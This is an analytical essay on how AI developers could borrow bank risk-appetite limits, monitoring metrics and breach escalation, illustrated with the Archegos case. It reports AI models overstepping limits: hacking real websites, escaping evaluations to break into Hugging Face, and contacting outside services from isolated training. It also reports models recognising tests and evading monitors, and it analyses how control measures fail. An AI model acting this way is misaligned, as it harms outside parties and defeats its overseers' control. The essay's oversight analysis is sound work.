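A ceiling is useful only if staff can estimate whether a model's risk exceeds it. Nuclear and aviation engineers estimate risk by breaking an accident into steps, working forwards from an initial failure to what could follow and backwards from the accident to its possible causes. Campos and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with experts estimating the probability of each step. They suggest, for instance, asking experts which cybersecurity task a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's odds of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points.

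An invented example shows what a board would get from such an exercise. Ten criminal groups a year use the model to attack a power grid, which none of them could have tried without it. Each has a 20% chance of finding a weakness, then a 40% chance of building a tool to exploit it, a 20% chance of getting in unnoticed, and a 25% chance of doing serious damage once inside. Multiplying these gives each group a 0.4% chance of success. With ten groups, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 4%, well below the 10% ceiling that Campos and colleagues use as an illustration.

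The experts will not know these percentages exactly. If each could be half or twice as high, and all four errors ran in the same direction, the yearly chance of an attack could be anywhere from 0.25% to about 48%. These extremes are unlikely because errors in different directions partly cancel, but experts who share a mistaken picture of criminals or of the model may well err in the same direction at every step.

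Staff can still learn from a range this wide. If most of the uncertainty comes from one step, they know to study that step next. They can also see which safeguard would reduce the final figure most. For example, if blocking certain requests halved the chance of building the tool, it would halve each group's chance of success, whatever the other percentages were.

### Risk in words at Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report breaks down one of its main dangers in much the same way, but with words where the power-grid example has percentages. The danger is that a model with access to important systems deliberately does harm, for instance by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post on the report, explains that Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from two unknown kinds. One would appear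 across most situations and the other only in particular ones. For each, the risk is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do, multiplied by the share of that harm nobody would prevent. The post collects these grades:

| Misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across most situations | Very low | Not graded | Somewhat low |
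| Unknown, only in some situations | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with chance) | Low |

A director cannot multiply the ratings across a row without knowing what probability each word stands for. Two "low" ratings multiply to one in a hundred if "low" means one in ten, but to one in a million if it means one in a thousand.

The grades also depend on one another, because many assume that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. If that assumption is false, several grades are too low at once, much as a fall in property prices can hit a bank's mortgages and commercial loans together. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. Its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, including three incidents in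 which they hacked real websites, and Anthropic found out only in a later review.

Anthropic put the overall risk from misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in February. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but cited recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty. Raising the grade was prudent, but a director could not tell from the two grades alone whether the risk had risen by 10% or tenfold. thezvi notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition, and would lean towards "medium".

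The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers, the programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's August report therefore also changed its February grade for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". Directors who read the original grade in February could not have known that it assumed protection that was partly missing.

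Anthropic has become less confident about automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its most concrete tests no longer detect increases in its models' abilities.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had already questioned Anthropic's reasoning about automated research in the February 2026 report. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about this risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. In March, METR was less critical of a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the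 evidence generally clear but wanted further analysis in places.

METR's criticism of the February report concerns its argument and does not show that the risk was high. It is hard to say more about the risk, because the evidence a company needs depends on what a grade such as "low" means. A few months of uneventful use might support a claim that the chance of catastrophe is below one in ten, but could not support a claim that it is below one in a million. The August report has had less outside scrutiny. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review, but thezvi reports that it had not.

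### Whether the numbers are too uncertain

Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main limitation of numerical ceilings. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers still understand poorly how models work and why they fail. Knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them and which targets are vulnerable. These gaps make it easier for staff who want to release a model to produce a low estimate.

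They propose using the ceiling mainly to help choose capability thresholds. The company first decides what chance of serious harm is acceptable. Staff then use a risk model to estimate how capable an AI model could be, with given safeguards, before the risk exceeded that level. The company tests new models against the resulting threshold because it can measure capabilities more reliably than the risk of a catastrophe. It may also compare a new risk estimate directly with the ceiling. If the estimate is too high, staff might have to inform the board or run more tests, but release would not be automatically banned.

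A company can guard against deliberately low risk estimates by asking different experts about different steps. For a biological attack, one expert might assess how the model helps with the initial idea and another how it helps with obtaining the materials. An expert who sees only one step will find it harder to work out which answer would clear the model for release.

A risk ceiling is more useful if the board sets it early. Once a company has built a model and promised it to customers, even a high risk can start to look acceptable. If the ceiling is already written down, managers who want to exceed it have to argue openly for a change.

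A board can also write its rule to account for uncertainty in the risk estimate. In the power-grid example, the central estimate of 4% is below the ceiling of 10%, but the top of the range, about 48%, is far above it. The board could require the top of the range to be below the ceiling, just as the small bank keeps $10 million in reserve in case its staff have underestimated the loss. This might block nearly every advanced model until the estimates improved. Directors who found that too strict could choose a less extreme upper estimate, such as one the experts thought had a 5% chance of being too low, and would at least know how much they were relying on the experts.

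### Buffers made of time and testing

Mehta proposes a system closer to bank capital requirements for models that developers use internally. A developer with a riskier model would have to devote more time and money to safety and undergo more independent audits, much as a bank with riskier assets holds more capital. The developer might also have to restrict the model's access to tools or slow its deployment.

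Three measurements determine the size of the buffer. One is an estimate of how far the damage could spread if the model misbehaved, calculated by multiplying the computing power used in training by scores between 0 and 1 for the model's autonomy and reach. A powerful model in near-total isolation would otherwise get a very low result, so Mehta adds a minimum reach score for the most capable models.

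Another measurement counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, adjusted for the experts' independence and access. In Mehta's provisional weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, while an hour with ordinary outside access counts as 0.2. If two teams are equally independent, 300 hours with full access therefore add more to the total than 1,000 hours with ordinary access. The remaining measurement scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

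The proposal depends on these quantities tracking danger well enough to base requirements on them, which nobody has yet shown. Mehta treats the weights as placeholders and suggests starting with a voluntary pilot, since the American agencies that might run the scheme have no power to compel reports. Models that detect a test and behave differently during it could also score better than they should.

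The autonomy and reach scores have a further weakness as a guide to acceptable risk, because Mehta defines them relative to other models in the industry. If a rival builds a more autonomous model, an existing model's score falls even though it is as dangerous as before. Mehta considers this an advantage for monitoring the whole sector, but it could make an unchanged danger look smaller to a single board every year.

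The buffers also serve only one of capital's two functions, because extra testing can make a catastrophe less likely but cannot pay for the damage afterwards. Mehta's scheme could help a company stay under a ceiling, and it might reasonably require more care from those who build more powerful models, but it would not determine where the board should set the ceiling.

### When other companies carry on

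A company can also object that stopping alone would achieve little, which is part of Anthropic's reason for no longer promising to pause regardless of what its competitors do. The objection is sometimes correct. Suppose that terrorists have a 1% chance each year of carrying out a major biological attack, that help from any one of five similar models would raise it to 3%, and that using more than one model would not raise it further. If four companies have released their models, the fifth can truthfully say that releasing its own makes no difference. But once all five models are available, each of the other four companies can say the same about its own, even though the five models together have tripled the risk.

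How much risk a board could accept depends on the baseline, the level of risk against which a company measures its own contribution. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase a model causes. They would measure that increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they find it unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models or the company's own earlier ones. If companies also count models they expect their competitors to release, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

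A board could ask how much risk a model adds compared with today's market and compared with a world without such models. In the terrorism example, the first figure is zero and the second is two percentage points. The first shows directors what their company would achieve by withdrawing, while the second shows how much danger they are helping to create and gives them a reason to seek an agreement with their competitors. Anthropic's August report discusses both absolute and marginal risk, which thezvi welcomes.

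The objection is weaker for accidents that begin inside the company. If a developer's internal model might escape its control, keeping the model switched off removes that risk, even if a competitor's model might also escape.

### Who may set the amount

Even with a perfect risk estimate, it would be unclear whether a private board has the right to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 1,000 strangers. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice.

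Until a regulator acts, however, the company decides how much risk to accept, whether or not it writes down a number. Every release carries some chance of harm, and a company that goes ahead has accepted it. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to state their tolerance, consult the public, seek guidance from regulators where they can, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept. Companies may be reluctant, not least because a written statement that some number of deaths is acceptable would be very damaging in court. But without a figure, the people who bear the risk will find it much harder to challenge the company's decision.

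A board and a public authority could share the decision, as they do in banking, where the law sets a bank's minimum capital and its directors choose how much risk to take with the rest. An authority could decide that all frontier AI developers together may create at most a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of an event that kills 1,000 people. With five developers, each might get a fifth of that, or 1 in 500,000. Each board would then set a lower limit for its own company, leaving a buffer against mistakes. Equal shares would be only a rough method, because the risks overlap when any one of several models would suffice for an attack. But a company that stayed within its share would have less reason to fear that its competitors were taking more risk, provided the authority could regulate them too.

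## Turning the statement into measurable limits

A company has to divide its overall ceiling on risk into limits that a single team can measure and control. Otherwise a trader can't tell how much to risk this morning, and an engineer can't tell whether to start a training run. Banks have long done this, and their main difficulty, which AI developers share, is that several risks can each be within their limits and still add up to more than the company's ceiling.

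### Three desks under one limit

Banks often express trading limits as value at risk, the loss a desk should exceed on only a small share of days. If a desk's one-day value at risk is $40 million at the 99% level, its staff expect it to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year.

Suppose a bank is much larger than the one in the earlier example. Its board limits the whole bank's value at risk to $100 million and gives each of three trading desks a limit of $40 million, which every desk uses in full. It can be reasonable for the desk limits to add up to $120 million, more than the limit for the whole bank, because the desks may rarely have their worst days together.

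This example assumes that each desk's daily results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Value at risk is then about 2.33 times the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results vary. If the desks' results are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up, and so do the squares of their values at risk. The bank's total is therefore √(40² + 40² + 40²), or about $69 million. If the desks always gain and lose together, the total is $120 million. Between these extremes, the total depends on the correlation between the desks' results, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together in proportion.

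| Correlation between each pair of desks | Bank's value at risk ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 98 |
| 0.75 | 110 |
| 1 | 120 |

Once the correlation passes about 0.54, the bank exceeds the board's limit even though no desk exceeds its own. Correlations also tend to rise in a crisis, when investors sell many kinds of asset at once. Staff who estimate them from calm years will therefore underestimate the total during a crisis.

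The board could cut each desk's limit to $33 million, which would keep the total under $100 million even if every desk reached its limit at once, but would leave much of the $100 million unused on most days. It could instead keep the $40 million limits and have staff check the combined figure every day. The FSB asks banks to stress-test the whole institution as well as its parts.

Value at risk also doesn't measure how bad the worst days could be. For example, a desk might sell insurance against a disaster that has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each day and would cost the bank $1 billion. A 99% value at risk leaves out this loss because its daily chance is below 1%. The AI catastrophes that a board would worry about are similarly rare, so a developer can copy how banks divide up their risk appetite, but it needs different measures.

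### What makes a limit usable

The 2013 Principles list several tests of a good limit:

- It is low enough to keep the institution within its risk appetite, allowing for the possibility that somebody breaches it.
- It is specific, and it responds to what the institution actually holds.
- Staff can measure it at regular intervals and report the result.
- It uses forward-looking assumptions.
- It covers concentrations, such as heavy lending to one borrower, industry or country.
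- The institution has not simply copied it from competitors or from the legal minimum.
- It is not overly complicated, ambiguous or subjective.

The FSB also warns that every extra limit costs something to monitor, so a bank has to balance completeness against expense.

Developers' safety frameworks pass some of these tests. They cover the timing and frequency of evaluations, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But some of their wording is ambiguous, such as "sufficiently minimized" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

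A bank usually wants to know about a problem before a desk reaches its limit. The Principles say executives should act in good time on exposures "close to" a limit as well as on those above it, but they do not define warning levels. For a $40 million limit, the bank might set a warning level of $32 million, at which the head of the desk has to explain the position and how it is likely to change.

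The right gap between the warning level and the limit depends on how fast the measured value can rise and how long it takes to bring down. If a desk's value at risk can grow by $5 million a day and its traders need two days to sell enough to reverse the growth, a warning at $38 million comes too late to prevent a breach.

### Risk indicators and control indicators

For AI developers, Campos and colleagues propose two kinds of measure, used in pairs. A risk indicator measures how dangerous a model could be, for example by its score on a set of hacking tasks. A control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by how many users bypass them each month. When the risk indicator reaches a set value, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one. If the company cannot meet that second value, it must pause development until it can.

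How much the safeguards must block depends on the board's ceiling and on the risk without safeguards. Suppose the board accepts a 1% annual chance of a major cyberattack using the company's model, and the chance would be 10% without safeguards. If blocking a given share of attempts reduces the risk by the same share, the safeguards must block at least 90% of attempts. If a more capable model would raise the risk without safeguards to 20%, they must block at least 95%, even though the board's ceiling hasn't changed.

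Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking problems, the company must secure the model against theft to a specified level, so that the chance of it causing $500 million of damage stays below 1% a year. They admit that nobody can yet link such measures to the chance of damage with much confidence. Without that link, a company may meet its limit on safeguards and still exceed the board's ceiling on risk.

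They also describe the overall ceiling as a budget, which the company divides among different abilities. A developer that wanted to improve its model's programming might allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other dangers. The bank does something similar with its three desks, and the developer would need the same check on the total.

Some risk indicators lie outside the company. Criminals might start using language models much more often, or someone might publish a tool that makes an existing model more capable. Either could make an unchanged model more dangerous, so testing a model once before release is not enough.

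### Measures with published figures

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how often models attack systems they have no permission to access. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

A rate like this is a fairly good risk indicator because an outside body produces it and a board can compare one model with the next. It does not measure the chance of a real attack, because customers would use the model with its safeguards on. The size of the jump also makes a warning level hard to use. A board with a warning level of 10% and a limit of 20% would have gone from no warning to a breach between these two models. To get an earlier warning, the company would have to run the test on partly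 trained versions.

The share of AI activity under monitoring is a control indicator. OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment in which they can use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). *OpenAI*, a Diario TI article on the monitoring system, reports that for models at least as capable as Astra, monitoring also covers every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

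What the company counts matters more than the percentage. Before July 2026, AI News reported that OpenAI's monitoring missed less than 0.1% of the activity of its internal coding agents. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems that month were in cybersecurity evaluations. Diario TI notes that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those evaluations. A board that saw only the figure for coding agents would have thought coverage almost complete. The limit should therefore apply to all activity in which a model can use tools, including tests and training, and the company needs a full list of that activity before it can calculate the share it monitors.

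OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. Managers who are short of computing power therefore have a reason to leave some activity unmonitored, which is a good argument for limiting how much they can leave out.

OpenAI has also published a stopping time. Its *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job has an identification number, which the computers running the model check before producing more output. They produce no more if somebody has ended the job, and they reject all requests if Control Room itself fails. The system covers OpenAI's research computers, while its public services have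 separate means of shutting a model down.

The 35 seconds cover only the last step, shutting the run down. In September, a model in training found a way to contact an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work as expected, staff were unsure whether to end the run, and somebody stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. Control Room would have shortened the run only slightly if staff had hesitated in the same way.

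A better limit would cover the whole time from the first unauthorised act to the end of its effects. The end matters because the research program around a model may keep running after the model has gone silent, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. OpenAI's August post already contained something like a limit for the middle of this period. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity, and for the most serious alerts it expected staff to pause the work if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The September run went on far longer than that.

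OpenAI has tested its newer monitors on a recording of the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an attack it had already studied. CIOL notes that the company has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

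A board would have less evidence about safeguard failures that testers find. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which describes its tests before release, OpenAI disclosed that the models had become easier to talk out of their safety rules. It said it had adjusted them in response, which thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes as a partial fix. More independent evidence may follow, because OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at the company for four months and will publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

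A raw count of failures would be misleading, because a company could halve it by hiring half as many testers. The board should ask for the number of serious failures per hundred hours of testing, and the total hours tested.

The number of overdue fixes is probably the easiest measure to introduce. Campos and colleagues want a developer to keep a register with an owner for every risk and an action plan with deadlines. Staff can use that register to count the serious weaknesses still open past their deadlines. Developers rarely publish this count, but their boards can still get it, and producing it requires no new science.

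### A set of limits for a fictional developer

Fernhill is an invented company whose board accepts at most a 1% chance a year that its models cause severe harm. Every number in the table is illustrative.

| Measure | Warning level | Limit | Owner | How often measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined chance of severe harm from a year's launches | 0.7% | 1% | Head of products | Before each launch |
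| Runs with out-of-scope attacks in an outside body's tests, safeguards off | 2% | 5% | Head of training | At set points in training and before launch |
| Tool-using activity without monitoring | 0.1% | 0.5% | Head of security | Daily |
| Planted incidents that the monitors miss | 5% | 10% | Head of monitoring | Monthly |
| Time from first unauthorised act to end of its effects | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | Head of infrastructure | Monthly drill and every real incident |
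| Serious safeguard failures per 100 hours of outside testing | 1 | 3 | Head of safeguards | Quarterly |
| Serious fixes past their deadline | 1 | 3 | Head of engineering | Weekly |

The chief risk officer stays independent, as in a bank, and owns none of these limits. The officer's staff calculate the figures, and each limit owner is responsible for keeping one figure down.

The combined limit on launches addresses the problem of the three desks. If Fernhill had only a rule that no launch may carry more than a 0.1% chance of severe harm, twelve launches in a year at exactly that level would carry a combined chance of 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%. The company would exceed the board's ceiling without breaking the rule. With the combined limit, it would get a warning at about the seventh launch and use up its allowance by the tenth.

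Independence between desks helps a bank because a good day on one can offset a bad day on another, but a safe launch cannot repair a catastrophe caused by a different launch. If the launches share a weakness, the chance that at least one goes wrong may be lower than 1.2%, but several could go wrong together and do more harm.

Fernhill measures two of its limits partly by staging incidents. Security staff secretly make an agent behave as if it were stealing data, then record whether the monitors detect it and how long the company takes to stop the agent. Without such drills, the company might not know whether a year with no recorded incidents really had none or whether it had missed them.

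### How many clean tests a limit needs

Showing that a failure is rare takes a surprising amount of testing. If a model fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, staff can therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, since a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

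| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

If the board limits failures to 1 in 10,000 runs, staff need about 30,000 runs without a failure to conclude that a model meets the limit. Even a model that fails only once in 100,000 runs, ten times better than the limit requires, would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in that test. If it failed once, staff would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to support the same conclusion. They should decide beforehand how to handle such a case, because otherwise they may be tempted to keep testing until the results meet the limit.

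The runs must also be independent. Trying 300 situations 100 times each makes 30,000 runs, but if the model always behaves the same way in a given situation, staff have made only 300 independent observations, and the upper bound is 1%.

The number of failures also depends on how many tasks the system performs. At 100,000 tasks a day, a limit of one failure per 10,000 tasks would allow ten failures a day, and the board would need to know what usually follows a failure before accepting that.

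Limits on safeguards can be much easier to check. Fernhill's monitors need to catch only about 30 planted incidents in a row to support its 10% limit on missed incidents. Several moderately reliable safeguards can also be strong together. OpenAI combines training the model to behave well, isolating it from other systems, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring what it does. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. But if the same attacks defeat all three, one in ten gets through. The board would therefore need the safeguards tested together, for the same reason the bank needs a combined figure for its desks.

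The 3/n rule also applies to real activity. OpenAI uses lightweight automatic detectors to choose much of what its more compute-intensive monitors examine. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company also sends on a random 5% of the activity that the detectors do not flag. Each missed case therefore has a 5% chance of being sampled. The company would need about 60 such cases to have a 95% chance of sampling even one, and the next monitor would still have to recognise it. Random checks are good at finding common problems but would probably miss a single serious one. For its most sensitive work, OpenAI sends all activity straight to the second stage.

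### What makes the figures misleading

The statistics assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi, who quotes these findings, argues that the earlier model often recognised tests without saying so. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, 30,000 clean runs count as only 3,000, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the clean runs provide no evidence about its behaviour in use.

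A developer can also try to set a limit on its models recognising when they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from September 2026 in which OpenAI advised companies to track this and to set thresholds at which it blocks further progress. But staff can only count the signs they can see, so a model that stopped mentioning its suspicions would appear to improve even if it still recognised tests.

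Test suites also become less informative as models improve. A new model may solve nearly every problem in a set of hacking tasks, leaving little room for the score to rise even if the next model is much more capable. Anthropic has already had this problem with its most concrete tests of automated research. For a risk indicator, the board can treat a score near the maximum as a breach, because the test can no longer rule out a higher level of danger. For a control indicator, a high score can be falsely reassuring, because safeguards may stop every attack in an old test only because the attacks are out of date. thezvi similarly suggests that if a more capable model gets similar scores on OpenAI's tests of good behaviour, the company may be falling behind.

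Staff can also improve a figure without reducing the risk. An engineer with an overdue repair might move the deadline, split the repair into a finished part and an unfinished one, or downgrade it from serious to moderate. Managers might choose testers who found little last time. This need not involve dishonesty, because a team under pressure will spend its time on whatever the board is counting. Fernhill could reduce the problem by having the chief risk officer's staff approve every deadline change, choose the outside testers, and vary the planted incidents each month without telling the monitoring team.

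The remaining gap is misuse that nobody thought to test. Passing a thousand tests on malware requests shows very little about how a model will handle a request for help with fraud, and even less about a harmful task split across several innocent-looking accounts. Running more of the same tests does not help. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that OpenAI looks for patterns across accounts after release. This can reveal misuse that no test covered, but only after the misuse has begun, so a board could not rely on it to prevent a harm that it would not accept even once.

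### Which limits hold up best

Fernhill's limits on monitoring coverage, stopping time and overdue fixes are the most robust. They measure what the company does, so a model cannot improve the figures by behaving well in a test, and the limits remain useful when a new model scores 100% on an old test. Staff can still manipulate the figures, but an auditor can compare the coverage figure with the list of running jobs, watch a drill, or check whether a fix works.

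The limit on missed incidents shows whether monitoring is switched on and whether it works, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that staff think to plant. OpenAI's replay of the July attack has the same weakness. Outside testers can help because they will try things that the company's staff have not considered.

However, these limits all measure control, and a company could meet every one of them with a model too dangerous to use at all. A stopping time of 60 minutes is no help if the model can do irreversible harm in five. Fernhill therefore still needs its risk indicators, despite the problems with tests. A model that attacks outside systems in 29% of test runs has shown that it can and sometimes will do so, whether or not it recognised the test. If it attacks nothing, it may be safe, or it may have noticed that it was being watched. Fernhill's board can reasonably stop a launch because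 of a bad test result alone, but it should require more than a good result before approving one.

The combined chance of severe harm is the least reliable figure in the table, because it depends on everything else, including expert guesses about events that have never happened. It is also the only figure in the same unit as the board's ceiling. Fernhill could keep it to compare launches, add up their risks, and make managers state their assumptions, while relying on the other six limits for daily control.

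## Escalating a breach to the board

A limit can protect people only if someone with the authority to stop the activity learns that staff have exceeded it. Banks therefore have rules on who must report a breach, to whom and how soon. Credit Suisse had such rules but still lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 on a client whose breaches its staff had known about for most of a year.

### A bank's procedure, step by step

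The small bank in the earlier examples limits its estimated loss on property loans in a very bad year to $12 million, and its latest estimate is $13 million. The OCC's guidelines for large American banks, which form Appendix D to Part 30 of its regulations, describe what should happen next. (A bank this small would be outside their scope, but its numbers are easy to follow.)

The head of property lending is supposed to notice the breach, and the chief risk officer's staff monitor the figure independently, so the bank does not have to rely on managers to report their own breaches. Under the guidelines, business units report on their limits to the risk department at least once a quarter, and the risk department reports to the board or its risk committee at least as often, though a trading desk would need much more frequent checks.

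The bank then grades the breach by the damage it could do. This breach is minor because the bank as a whole is still $3 million below its $20 million appetite. If falling prices pushed the property figure up to $17 million, the total would reach $21 million and exceed that appetite.

The grade of a breach determines who is told about it. The FSB wants the head of a business unit to report all breaches promptly to the chief risk officer and senior management, whatever their size. The chief risk officer must promptly tell the chief executive and the board about a material breach that could take the bank past its appetite, especially one that endangers its finances. The small bank's directors could therefore learn of the $13 million in their next regular report, but they should be told about the $17 million at once.

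For serious breaches, the bank also informs its supervisor. The FSB leaves it to the chief executive to write the policy for doing so. The OCC similarly expects a bank to decide in advance when and how it will notify the board, the managers concerned, the internal auditors and the OCC itself.

The bank must also describe in writing how it has resolved or will resolve the breach. The small bank might stop new property lending until repayments bring the estimate below $12 million, and state the month it expects that to happen. Without a date, directors cannot tell whether the bank is fixing the breach slowly or has stopped trying.

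The people responsible for a breach should face consequences that depend on how large it was, how often breaches occur and whether the same one recurs. A manager who slightly exceeds a limit once might only have to explain it, while one who does so every quarter might lose part of a bonus.

Under the American guidelines, the risk department should also tell the board or its risk committee if it disagrees significantly with the chief executive about a risk, or if the chief executive is not making business units follow the rules.

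Neither document gives a deadline in hours or days for reporting a breach. The FSB uses phrases such as "promptly" and "in a timely manner", which each bank has to turn into actual times. An OCC proposal to raise the size threshold for the American guidelines, apparently still pending in late 2026, would cut the number of banks they cover from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026).

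### Archegos and Credit Suisse

Archegos Capital Management was the private investment firm of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It bet on shares through swaps, contracts under which Credit Suisse paid Archegos when the shares rose and Archegos paid Credit Suisse when they fell. Credit Suisse held a deposit, called margin, in case the shares fell so far that Archegos could not pay. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the standard deposit on new swaps from an average of 20% of their value to 7.5%. Staff in the United States negotiated and monitored the swaps, while the bank recorded them in its British subsidiaries, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor.

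After the loss, a committee of Credit Suisse's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. The resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews and more than 10 million documents and other records. It gives two measures of the bank's exposure. Potential exposure was the most the bank expected to lose if Archegos defaulted, excluding the worst 5% of cases. Scenario exposure was the amount the bank would lose in a specified market crash.

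| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | More than $200 million | $20 million |
| 16 July 2020 | Scenario exposure | More than $600 million | $250 million |
| 22 July 2020 | Scenario exposure | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Just under $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September 2020 | Scenario exposure, milder crash | Nearly $500 million | $250 million |

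Archegos exceeded its limit on potential exposure for much of 2020. From 22 July it also exceeded its scenario limit almost every week until it defaulted eight months later. The figure for 1 September is lower partly because the managers who dealt with Archegos had persuaded the risk department to assume a milder crash. Early in 2021 the risk department raised the potential exposure limit to $50 million and the scenario limit to $500 million, and Archegos exceeded those too.

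Staff had a reason to discount some of the warnings. In January 2020 the bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure, and both the business and the risk department came to doubt the results for all clients. But they kept using the measure without settling whether it was wrong, so a reading of 26 times the limit caused little alarm. The bank eventually lost about ten times the exposure shown in that reading.

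The bank had also recently created a committee for this kind of problem. In March 2020 it had lost $214 million when another fund, Malachite, defaulted after far exceeding its limits. The board demanded an investigation, and one result was a monthly committee to examine clients that brought in little revenue for the risk they carried. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer chaired the committee, and the global head of equities was a member.

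The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020. Members heard about the client's large positions, its breaches, and steps that the business and the risk department had already agreed. They asked the risk department to report any changes and to present the client again at a later meeting, but they set no date for that meeting and no deadline for ending the breaches. They did not discuss Archegos again for nearly six months.

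When the committee next discussed Archegos, on 8 March 2021, Archegos had $20 billion of positions in the swaps business, four times as much as the next-largest client. The committee decided to move Archegos within a couple of weeks to a deposit that would rise with the risk. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for another $250 million. The terms the bank had already proposed to Archegos would have increased the deposit by about $1.3 billion. Archegos kept cancelling calls about those terms, and between 11 and 19 March the bank paid it $2.4 billion of spare margin, which both the business and the risk department approved.

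The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer learned of the problem on the evening of 24 March, when Archegos said it could not meet the next day's payments. Neither could recall hearing of the client before. Investigators found no evidence that any senior executive on the committee had passed its warnings upward. Archegos defaulted on 26 March.

Credit Suisse completed the first steps of the procedure by detecting the breaches and telling its risk department, but nobody told the board or set a firm date for fixing them. The bank acted against staff only after it had lost the money, when it removed nine executives, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to BNN Bloomberg. The bank also introduced strict time limits for correcting breaches.

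Directors commissioned this account and had some interest in its placing the fault below the board. It still criticizes senior managers harshly, and the dates of the committee's two discussions do not depend on anyone's memory. In 2020, a junior analyst in the risk department complained to his supervisor that the unit checking Archegos's risk was short of reliable staff and run by a former salesman. The supervisor agreed, and when they raised the problem with the unit, they were told it was making progress. If a rule had sent every breach to the board after a fixed time, escalation would not have depended on the analyst's persistence.

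### Routes to the board at OpenAI and Anthropic

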